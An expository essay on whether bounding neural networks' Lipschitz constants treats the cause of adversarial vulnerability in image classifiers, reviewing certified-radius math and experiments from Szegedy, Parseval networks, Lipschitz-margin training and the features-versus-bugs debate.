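# Does bounding Lipschitz constants treat the cause of adversarial vulnerability?

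## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it limit adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial example is an input to a classifier, most often an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. A function's Lipschitz constant caps how fast its output can change as its input changes. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers have learned to build neural networks with a small Lipschitz constant that is known in advance. For each image, they can then prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the network's prediction. These networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about what the shortfall means.

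In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit two groups with independently discovering adversarial vulnerability in 2013. Biggio and colleagues showed how to evade several kinds of classifier by searching for a harmful change to the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, correctly recognised a series of pictures but labelled them "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

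Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore handle typical disturbances well and still fail on the worst one, whose effect a Lipschitz constant limits.

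### Distances and scores

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, added to the first. Its Euclidean size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its maximum-coordinate size is the largest absolute value among its entries.

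The maximum-coordinate and Euclidean sizes of a perturbation can differ a good deal. If an attacker shifts every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step (1/255), the maximum-coordinate size is about 0.004 and the Euclidean size is about 0.217. A common benchmark allows a Euclidean perturbation of 36/255, or about 0.141. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 of them by about two-thirds of a step each.

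An image classifier uses a continuous score function, written F here, to compute a number for each class from the pixels. These numbers are also called logits, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. The label itself cannot change gradually, because at the border between "cat" and "dog" an arbitrarily small change to the pixels can switch it. Brau and colleagues point out that no classifier that ever changes its answer can satisfy a Lipschitz condition on its labels, so a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose score function satisfies it.

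### The constant as a steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars denote Euclidean length. The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who wrote down an early form of it in 1864.

The graph of a function with one input and one output is like the profile of a road, and the Lipschitz constant L is the road's steepest gradient, uphill or downhill. If L is 0.1, a walker who travels 100 metres horizontally ends up at most 10 metres higher or lower than the start, whatever the road does in between.

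This definition is global because it covers all pairs of inputs, however far apart. A local Lipschitz constant imposes the same kind of bound only within a small ball around a given input. On a wide plain with a single cliff, the global constant is the slope of the cliff, while the local constant away from it is close to zero. Trained classifiers seem to have roughly this shape. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a network to separate two-dimensional points into three classes. The problem was small enough for them to measure the slope almost everywhere, and they found the steepest places near the boundaries between classes.

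### From the constant to a certified radius

Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class y. For any other class j, let g = F_y(x) − F_j(x) be the gap between the scores of y and j. If a perturbation δ changes the score of y by a and the score of j by b, the new gap is g + a − b. The score of j can reach the score of y only if b − a is at least g.

The Lipschitz condition limits the movement of the whole list of scores, and a and b are two entries in that movement. Hence

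√(a² + b²) ≤ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

It remains to find how large b − a can be under that limit. Multiplying out the squares gives (b − a)² + (b + a)² = 2(a² + b²). The term (b + a)² cannot be negative, so (b − a)² is at most 2(a² + b²), and therefore

b − a ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The factor of √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival score rises by the same amount. The factor would be 2 if both scores could change by the full L‖δ‖ at once, but L‖δ‖ limits the Euclidean norm of the two changes together.

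The margin is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. The runner-up has the least ground to make up, so if it cannot catch up, no other class can. The prediction therefore stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave a similar proof in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The √2 factor depends on the setting. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state the version for other distances in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and the √2 becomes a 2 when maximum-coordinate distance is used for both inputs and scores. With only two classes, a network can output a single number whose sign gives the label. The radius is then the absolute value of that number divided by L. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) start from this form in *LipNeXt*.

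For a network with L = 1, an image passes at the benchmark radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, if its margin is at least √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. If "cat" scores 0.62 and "dog" 0.38, the margin is 0.24 and the certified radius is 0.17, so the image passes. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.40, the margin is 0.15 and the certified radius is only 0.106, so the image fails, although nobody has shown that a successful attack on it exists.

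Certified robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, so a large margin means little by itself. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, makes the margin ten times larger but leaves the ratio unchanged. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 started with a margin of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. Since a margin can shrink by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, that network's constant L must be at least about 100. The other network had a constant of at most 1. Its certified radius at the same image was about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

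### Three ways to count correct answers under attack

A certificate guarantees only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, even if that prediction is wrong, as when the network mistakes a cat for a dog. The measures in use therefore combine stability with correctness.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation up to a stated size. Using this second measure means assuming that such a perturbation never changes the true label. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) states this assumption as a requirement that inputs with different true labels lie at least twice the perturbation size apart.

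Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a large network exactly. Deciding whether any perturbation in the ball changes a prediction is NP-complete for common network types, so the known exact methods can take too long to be practical as networks grow. Researchers instead estimate upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

The upper end of the bracket comes from running known attacks and counting the inputs that the classifier still gets right. An input that withstands every perturbation certainly withstands the ones an attack happens to try, so robust accuracy cannot exceed this count. It may be well below it, because the attack may have missed something. The lower end is certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Each of these is robust by proof, so CRA cannot exceed robust accuracy. It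 too may be well off, because an input without a certificate may be perfectly safe. In short,

CRA ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under known attacks.

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked their own networks against this ordering. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and accuracy under attack was higher than CRA at every perturbation size they tried.

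A better attack can lower the upper figure years later, and this has happened often. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that many defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 were found inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. A certificate, by contrast, remains valid as long as the constant behind it is correct. If the estimate of L is too low, every radius computed from it is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which faulty software produced false certificates. An audit of a published certification program produced a model that the program reported as certified at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of handwritten test digits, although adversarial examples existed inside that radius.

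### Why the constant of a network is hard to pin down

All this assumes we know L. Computing it exactly for a trained network is also intractable in general (NP-hard, as Luo and colleagues note), so people usually compute an upper bound from the network's structure.

A network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next, and their constants multiply. If the first layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 3, and the second by at most 2, together they can stretch it by at most 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The ReLU, the usual step between such layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1, so the product of the matrix constants is an upper bound on the whole network's constant. The attention layers of transformers, the design behind today's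 language models, are an exception because in their standard form they have no finite global constant. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this product arguably the most popular bound for large networks but say it can be overly conservative.

The product bound can be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, each has a constant of 2, so the product bound is 4. But together the two layers leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only when a difference between inputs can reach every layer in the direction that layer stretches most, which need not happen in real networks.

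The product bound's error compounds with depth. In their three-class problem in the plane, Khromov and Singh put the true constant at about 144 and the product bound at 389, a tolerable overestimate. For ResNet50, a standard deep network trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, the product exceeded the steepest slope they measured at actual images by about 40 orders of magnitude. Measured slopes give only a lower bound, so the true constant lies somewhere between the two. But when they searched for steeper slopes in a smaller relative of ResNet50, by blending the images that had the steepest slopes, the slopes less than doubled, so the true constant is probably near the bottom of that range.

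If the bound is too large by anything like that factor, dividing a margin by it certifies nothing, even if the network is robust. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that small layer bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. How far the bound exceeds the true constant also depends on training. In a small ordinary network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times too large. When they trained the same design with the bound as part of the objective, that factor fell to about 1.4, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The now common 1-Lipschitz networks go further and keep every layer's constant at or below 1, so the product is also at most 1.

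### Two views of the cause

A small Lipschitz constant is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. A function that gives every image the same scores has a constant of zero, so no perturbation can change its prediction, but it is useless as a classifier. The dispute is about networks with constants between zero and that of an ordinary network.

On one view, the root cause of adversarial vulnerability is that trained networks amplify small input changes far more than the task requires, and bounding the Lipschitz constant removes the excess. If so, constrained networks lose accuracy because of flaws in current designs and training methods, and the loss should shrink as these improve.

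On the other view, networks are sensitive because of what they learn. Ordinary data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. A classifier that relies on them has to react sharply to small changes, so a bound that prevents this also keeps it from using some of the information it relied on.

The claim that the bound treats the cause is therefore fairly demanding, because it implies that lowering the sensitivity would remove the vulnerability without removing what makes the classifier accurate.

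## Why is high sensitivity thought to be the root problem?

High sensitivity is thought to be the root problem because trained networks can amplify small changes to their input many times over. An adversarial example needs this amplification, since a small perturbation has to close the whole margin between the top class and a rival. So if a cap on the Lipschitz constant prevents the amplification, adversarial examples should disappear. This argument is still current. Luo and colleagues describe Lipschitz continuity as a property that governs both a network's robustness and how well it generalises to new data.

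### How much a network can amplify

Szegedy and colleagues looked for where instability could arise in AlexNet by computing the largest factor by which each layer's weights can lengthen the difference between two inputs. The five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. The three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these eight bounds is about 790,000, leaving aside AlexNet's normalisation layers, so a perturbation of length 0.1 could in principle move the scores by about 79,000.

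Brau and colleagues take these large bounds to explain why two almost identical images can receive very different scores. The figures can't establish this, because they are only upper bounds. Szegedy and colleagues also had no robust network to compare with AlexNet, and they suggested penalising the bounds during training but did not try it. Their analysis showed that AlexNet's weights leave room for huge amplification, but not that this causes adversarial vulnerability or even correlates with it.

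Networks that have been attacked provide better evidence. One ResNet-56, for example, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100. So the claim that ordinary networks can greatly amplify small changes is fairly secure, even if the early figures were too large.

### Why an adversarial example needs a steep slope

The link between amplification and adversarial examples is a theorem. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a local form of it in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Suppose the score of the predicted class exceeds that of class j by g. For the score of class j to match it, a perturbation δ must close this gap over a distance of ‖δ‖. The gap's average slope is then at least g/‖δ‖, so the slope must be at least that steep somewhere between the original and perturbed images.

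Turned round, this gives a guarantee. Let S(R) be the steepest slope of the gap anywhere within distance R of the image. No perturbation smaller than both R and g/S(R) can bring class j level. Hein and Andriushchenko take the smallest such value over all rival classes and then choose the R that makes the result largest:

guaranteed radius = max over R of min( R, smallest g/S(R) over all rivals ).

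The choice of R matters because a smaller ball usually contains gentler slopes, but the guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball. Suppose there is one rival and the gap is 2. If the steepest slope within 0.5 of the image is 10, the guarantee is 2/10, or 0.2. If the steepest slope within 0.3 is 5, then 2/5 is 0.4, but the guarantee is limited to the ball's radius of 0.3, which is still better than the larger ball's 0.2.

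This guarantee is unaffected by steep places far from the image or by changes that raise all scores equally, since such changes cannot alter the prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko found that, in networks with a single hidden layer, the guarantee was up to about eight times as large as the corresponding one from a global constant. They could not compute it for deep networks, where the amount of computation grows rapidly with each layer.

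Tsuzuku and colleagues tested how well slopes and margins predict the distance to adversarial examples. In a small network, they divided each image's margin by the steepest slope they could find near it, and compared the result with the smallest perturbation that an attack called DeepFool needed. That perturbation was about 1.8 times the predicted distance in an ordinary network, and more than 2.4 times in a network trained on attacked images. Local slope relative to margin is therefore a decent guide to how vulnerable an image is.

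Saying that a prediction flips within a short distance is almost the same as saying that the gap between class scores falls steeply relative to its size. The theorem is secure for that reason, but it cannot show what causes the steepness. It also applies only to slopes near the image. Hein and Andriushchenko remark that an ideal robust classifier would be roughly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. Such a classifier would have a large global Lipschitz constant but no adversarial examples near its inputs.

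### Early attempts to reduce sensitivity

Experiments can test whether reducing sensitivity removes adversarial examples. Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with a penalty on the average squared slope of the differences between class scores, measured at the training images. For handwritten digits, this increased both the guaranteed radius and the size of the perturbation an attack needed, while test error stayed similar or fell. In one example, an attack on a network trained with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) needed a perturbation of size 1.2 to make the network classify a 1 as an 8, and the image still plainly showed a 1. With the new penalty, the attack needed a perturbation of size 2.6, and the resulting image looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

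The results were less clear on other data. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not significantly improve the guarantees for the single-layer networks. On German traffic signs, dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave clearly better predictions than the penalty and about the same resistance to attack. In a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, the penalty made the perturbations needed to change the network's prediction two to three times as large, though without a guarantee and with slightly lower accuracy. Because the penalty intervenes on the network's slopes, these results are evidence of more than correlation. But it acts only on slopes at the training images, so the network can still be steep between them.

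Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, set out to limit every layer. They started from an inequality for the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

average worst-case loss ≤ average ordinary loss + λ · L · ε.

Here ε is the size of the perturbation, L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss function, which is at most √2 for the usual choice of loss. If L is small, an attacker can increase the loss only slightly.

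To keep L small, they held the rows of each weight matrix W close to orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length 1. A matrix with such rows cannot lengthen any vector. After every training step they replaced W by

(1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where β is a small number such as 0.0003. If the matrix stretches some direction by a factor s, this update changes the factor to s + βs(1 − s²). Factors above 1 shrink and factors below 1 grow. Where an ordinary network adds the outputs of two branches, a Parseval network takes a weighted average, because a sum can double the constant.

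The constraint seemed to improve both accuracy and robustness, which looked like strong support for the sensitivity view. On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network classified 96.28% of clean images correctly, against 95.63% for an ordinary network. When the perturbation was about one-hundredth of the length of the image, the figures were 81.76% and 76.62%. With perturbations of the same relative size on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they were 55.41% and 44.62%.

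However, Cisse and colleagues used a weak attack, which takes a single step in a direction that increases the loss. They also tried adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data and places no explicit cap on L. At perturbations a little over twice as large, an ordinary network with adversarial training got 84.87% right, while a Parseval network without it got 69.10%. This comparison favors adversarial training, since the same kind of single-step attack was used in training and testing. Still, it suggests that there are other ways to gain robustness than a layer-by-layer constraint, and perhaps more effective ones.

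### Training for the margin as well

Lipschitz-margin training, developed by Tsuzuku and colleagues, acts on the ratio of the margin to L, which determines the certified radius. The user chooses a target radius c. At each training step, the method computes an upper bound on L and adds √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original margin exceeds √2 · c · L, which is the condition for a certified radius above c. Training can meet this condition by increasing the margin, reducing L, or both.

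Tsuzuku and colleagues compared four ways of training a 16-layer network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One was spectral norm regularisation, which penalises the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a harmful perturbation over many steps. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

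| Size of perturbation | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

The Parseval network was no more robust than the one with weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a common type of layer that divides each signal by its typical spread and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the spread is small, the layer amplifies the signal, which can undo the effect of the constraint on the weights. They say the original Parseval experiments also used batch normalisation.

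This weakens the Parseval results as evidence for or against the sensitivity view. Cisse and colleagues changed the training and the network became more robust, but they did not establish that the whole network's Lipschitz constant had fallen, so something else may have caused the improvement. For the same reason, the poor result on house numbers does not count against the sensitivity view.

Lipschitz-margin training includes batch normalisation in its bound. It more than doubled accuracy under attack at size 0.5, while lowering accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. The certified bound guarantees only part of this robustness. The median certified radius was just above 0.029, yet more than half the images withstood the attack at size 0.5, which is about 17 times larger. The network may have been much smoother than its bound implied, or the attack, which ran once for 100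 steps, may have missed harmful perturbations.

The small network whose median certified radius rose to 1.02 with this method gives a cleaner result. In an ordinary network of the same design, DeepFool succeeded at a median distance of 0.97, a distance at which a typical image in the certified network was provably safe. A weak attack cannot explain this difference, because the 1.02 radius is proven and the attack on the ordinary network succeeded. Of the early results, this is the best evidence that sensitivity relative to margin is a cause of vulnerability, in the sense that changing it changes the outcome. It does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constant, because the method also acts on the margin.

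### Two networks with the same accuracy

A constrained network might owe some of its robustness to being a worse classifier. If it ignores most of the detail in an image, an attacker has less to exploit. A more recent comparison addresses this by matching clean accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks that each classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.2 for one and 7,618.8 for the other, with distances measured by the root mean square of the coordinates. In Euclidean terms, with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the bounds are about 0.87 and 435.

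They attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with perturbations of increasing Euclidean size. The network with the smaller Lipschitz bound lost accuracy more slowly. Its average probability for the correct class was lower on clean images, but it fell gradually as the perturbations grew, while the other network's fell sharply.

The two networks had the same width, depth and training data, went through the data 20 times each, and reached matching accuracy, which rules out several simple explanations. But the training differed in more than the constraint. The sensitive network used AdamW, a standard optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), with weight decay. The other used a newer optimiser called Muon, a different learning rate, and a procedure that limits the largest stretching factors of each weight matrix. The choice of optimiser matters because, when Newhouse and colleagues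 trained 1,600 such networks, they found that Muon gave lower Lipschitz bounds and lower validation loss than AdamW even with ordinary weight decay. Isolating the effect of the constraint would require using Muon to train networks with and without the constraint, then matching their accuracies again.

The comparison is also between upper bounds, which differ by a factor of about 500. The true constants may differ by much less. Newhouse and colleagues' language model with 145 million parameters is an extreme example of a loose bound. It matched its unconstrained baseline in accuracy, but its Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴. On a large batch of text, the largest value inside this model was only 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, and they conclude that the model operates far from its worst case. They also did not report the margins of the two image networks, so we can't tell how much of the difference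 in robustness the ratio of margin to slope would predict.

The evidence is therefore only a partly controlled correlation. It still shows that the more sensitive network gained no clean accuracy from its extra sensitivity. But 45% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, on which Cisse and colleagues' ordinary network had reached more than 95% eight years earlier. The easy half of the images may not require much sensitivity, and the comparison doesn't show whether the rest do.

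### Where the argument is weakest

Later evidence challenges the inference that a cap removes adversarial examples more than it challenges the other two steps. The inference holds only if the cap leaves the margins largely intact. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that merely rescaling the scores lowers the constant but leaves every adversarial example in place. The early remark by Szegedy and colleagues that small bounds exclude adversarial examples needs the same qualification, because the bounds have to be small relative to the margin.

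A useful cap must therefore still let training find large margins on the correct side. Early results suggested that a cap could reduce accuracy. When Szegedy and colleagues increased the weight decay of a simple linear digit classifier, the average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. When Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the target radius on house numbers from 0.01 to 0.1 and modified some layers, the median certified radius grew to more than 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%. In some trained networks measured later, greater smoothness did not bring greater robustness. A theorem known as the law of robustness also implies that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting it without that requirement.

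The experiments support the claim that lowering sensitivity relative to the margin makes a network harder to attack. They do not show that high sensitivity is the root cause, because they do not explain why ordinary training produces steep slopes near the data. If those slopes serve a purpose, removing them will also do some harm.

Researchers working on Lipschitz bounds noticed this gap early. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that their layer bounds could not explain why adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. They split the handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations designed for one network and then enlarged made the other misclassify 43% of images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If each network were merely highly sensitive in its own arbitrary directions, there would be little reason for both to fail on the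 same images. Tsuzuku and colleagues suspected that the Parseval constraint could even be harmful, because it keeps all stretching factors near 1 and so prevents a network from damping unneeded features.

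## Why is sensitivity thought to be a symptom of the features that networks learn?

Ordinary training may produce steep slopes near the data because some of the patterns that best predict the label are small. High sensitivity would then be a symptom of what the network has learned. This would also explain why two networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of the data failed on many of the same images, since both would have learned the same patterns.

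### The slope needed to read a small feature

Suppose two images from different classes are identical except for one feature, which is +δ in the first and −δ in the second. The feature could be a single number or a faint pattern spread over many pixels, as long as its Euclidean size is δ. A classifier gets both images right with a margin of m.

Take the score of the first class minus the score of the second. This gap is m at the first image and −m at the second, so it changes by 2m over a distance of 2δ. Somewhere in between, its slope must be at least

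2m / 2δ = m/δ.

The guaranteed radius is the margin divided by the steepest slope, so it is at most m ÷ (m/δ) = δ. No classifier that labels the two images differently can guarantee both a larger radius, because the line between them is 2δ long and the decision boundary has to cross it. At least one image therefore lies within δ of the boundary.

For example, if δ is 0.05 and m is 0.20, the margin a network with L = 1 needs at the benchmark radius of 0.141, then the slope of the gap must be at least 4. The gap can change at most √2 · L times as fast as the input, so L must be at least 4/√2, or about 2.8. A network with L = 1 can still classify both images correctly, but only with a margin of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07, and a certified radius of 0.05. Removing the cap on L would allow a larger margin without making the images safer, because the slope grows with the margin. If δ were 0.5, a slope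 of 0.4 would be enough for the same margin.

A classifier must therefore be steep to read a small feature with a useful margin. The derivation doesn't show how much real classifiers depend on such features, and it considers only one at a time, though small features can add up. If two classes differ in 100 perpendicular features of size ±0.05, each image is √100 × 0.05 = 0.5 from the midpoint. A classifier that weighs all 100 equally can withstand any perturbation smaller than 0.5, which is ten times the limit for a classifier that relies on only one of them.

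### Features that are useful but not robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that adversarial examples result from patterns that predict the label on new data. Much earlier work had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by high-dimensional inputs or by accidents of the training sample.

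"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function from images to numbers, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

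The feature of size ±δ fits this definition. Dividing it by δ scales it to variance 1 and gives it a slope of 1/δ. The average of y · f(x) is then 1 on ordinary images and 1 − ε/δ under perturbations of size ε, so the feature is robustly useful only if ε is smaller than δ, the same limit as before.

Ordinary training ignores this difference because it rewards a feature only for how well it predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case in which each class has a Gaussian distribution. If the coordinates vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first coordinate averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with variance 1, and the second averages 0.05 and −0.05, with variance 0.0001. Their weights are then 1 and 500, so at a typical point of the positive class they contribute 1 and 25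 to the score. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.06 subtracts 30 from the score and flips the prediction.

No classifier for these data is more accurate than this one, so training it better for accuracy would not remove its steepness. The two views differ on this point. In the same model, training against attacks leaves the means unchanged but treats the low-variance coordinates as noisier than they are, which lowers their weights and somewhat reduces accuracy. This loss is not inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds a fragile one.

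### Training on one kind of feature at a time

Ilyas and colleagues built altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set to find out whether real images contain both kinds of feature. For the "robust" version, they used an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to x. They then gave the adjusted image the label of x. Anything in x that the robust network did not respond to should then be unrelated to the label. They built a "non-robust" version in the same way using an ordinary network.

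They then trained new networks on each version in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly, with perturbations measured in Euclidean distance.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
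| Ordinary training, robust version | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, non-robust version | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the smaller attack from about 4% to 48%, without bounding the network's Lipschitz constant or using attacks during training. This should not have happened if ordinary training produced excess sensitivity regardless of the data. But at attack size 0.5, training on the robust version of the data achieved less than a third of the robustness of adversarial training, so the data is very unlikely to be the whole explanation.

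A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training image, added a perturbation of size at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images. When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%.

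The perturbations might have carried a little visible information about the new class. To control for this, Ilyas and colleagues shifted the labels in a fixed pattern, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled a frog. A network that learned from the visible content would then consistently pick the wrong class and do worse than guessing. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

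The features also explain why different networks fail on the same adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted labels. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these labels.

The commentary *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* instead interpreted the experiment as distillation, in which the new network copies the old one by learning from its outputs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment works across different network designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights, only the features, as they had proposed. This seems right to me as far as the experiment goes, because copying a network's arbitrary errors would not help on ordinary test images.

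### Adversarial examples without useful features

Some adversarial examples, however, contain nothing useful. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean size of 2.5, the search succeeded on 99.3% of images, but only 1.7% of the results fooled a newly trained network. A standard attack succeeded on 99.9% of images, and 82.5% of its results fooled the new network.

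Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the standard adversarial examples classified 33.2% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on the new ones classified 2.8% correctly and gave the shifted label for 70.8%, as would be expected if it had learned only from the visible content of the images.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no small useful pattern. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran explains that fitting the wrong labels requires a high Lipschitz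 constant. This example fits the sensitivity view, since the high constant does not improve accuracy on new images.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had said from the start that vulnerability could have other causes, and they claimed that fixing those bugs would not remove the adversarial examples that come from features. They added that networks learn nothing useful from training on perturbations that don't transfer to other networks, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

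Another criticism is that non-robust features may be "useful" mainly for ordinary training with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on robust and non-robust image sets, using either labels or one of three self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. For each method, they fitted a simple classifier to what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy for ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labels but only 0.074 with a self-supervised method that compares altered copies of an image.

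Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to trigger a chosen label. I think the comparison goes too far, because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary test images, whereas non-robust features help to classify them. The slope argument requires a small pattern that predicts the label, but the pattern need not also help to fill in missing patches. Still, the results suggest that the small patterns a network learns depend on the training task as well as on the images.

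### Separating the two kinds of adversarial example

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is by checking whether an adversarial example made for one network also changes the average prediction of four others trained in the same way. They divided the size of that change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks respond to the example much as they would to an image of the new class. A score near 0 marks what they call an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to one network.

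They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that searches for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured by their largest coordinate. "Bugs" here are successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10.

| Size of perturbation | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: share of bugs | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: share of bugs |
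|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

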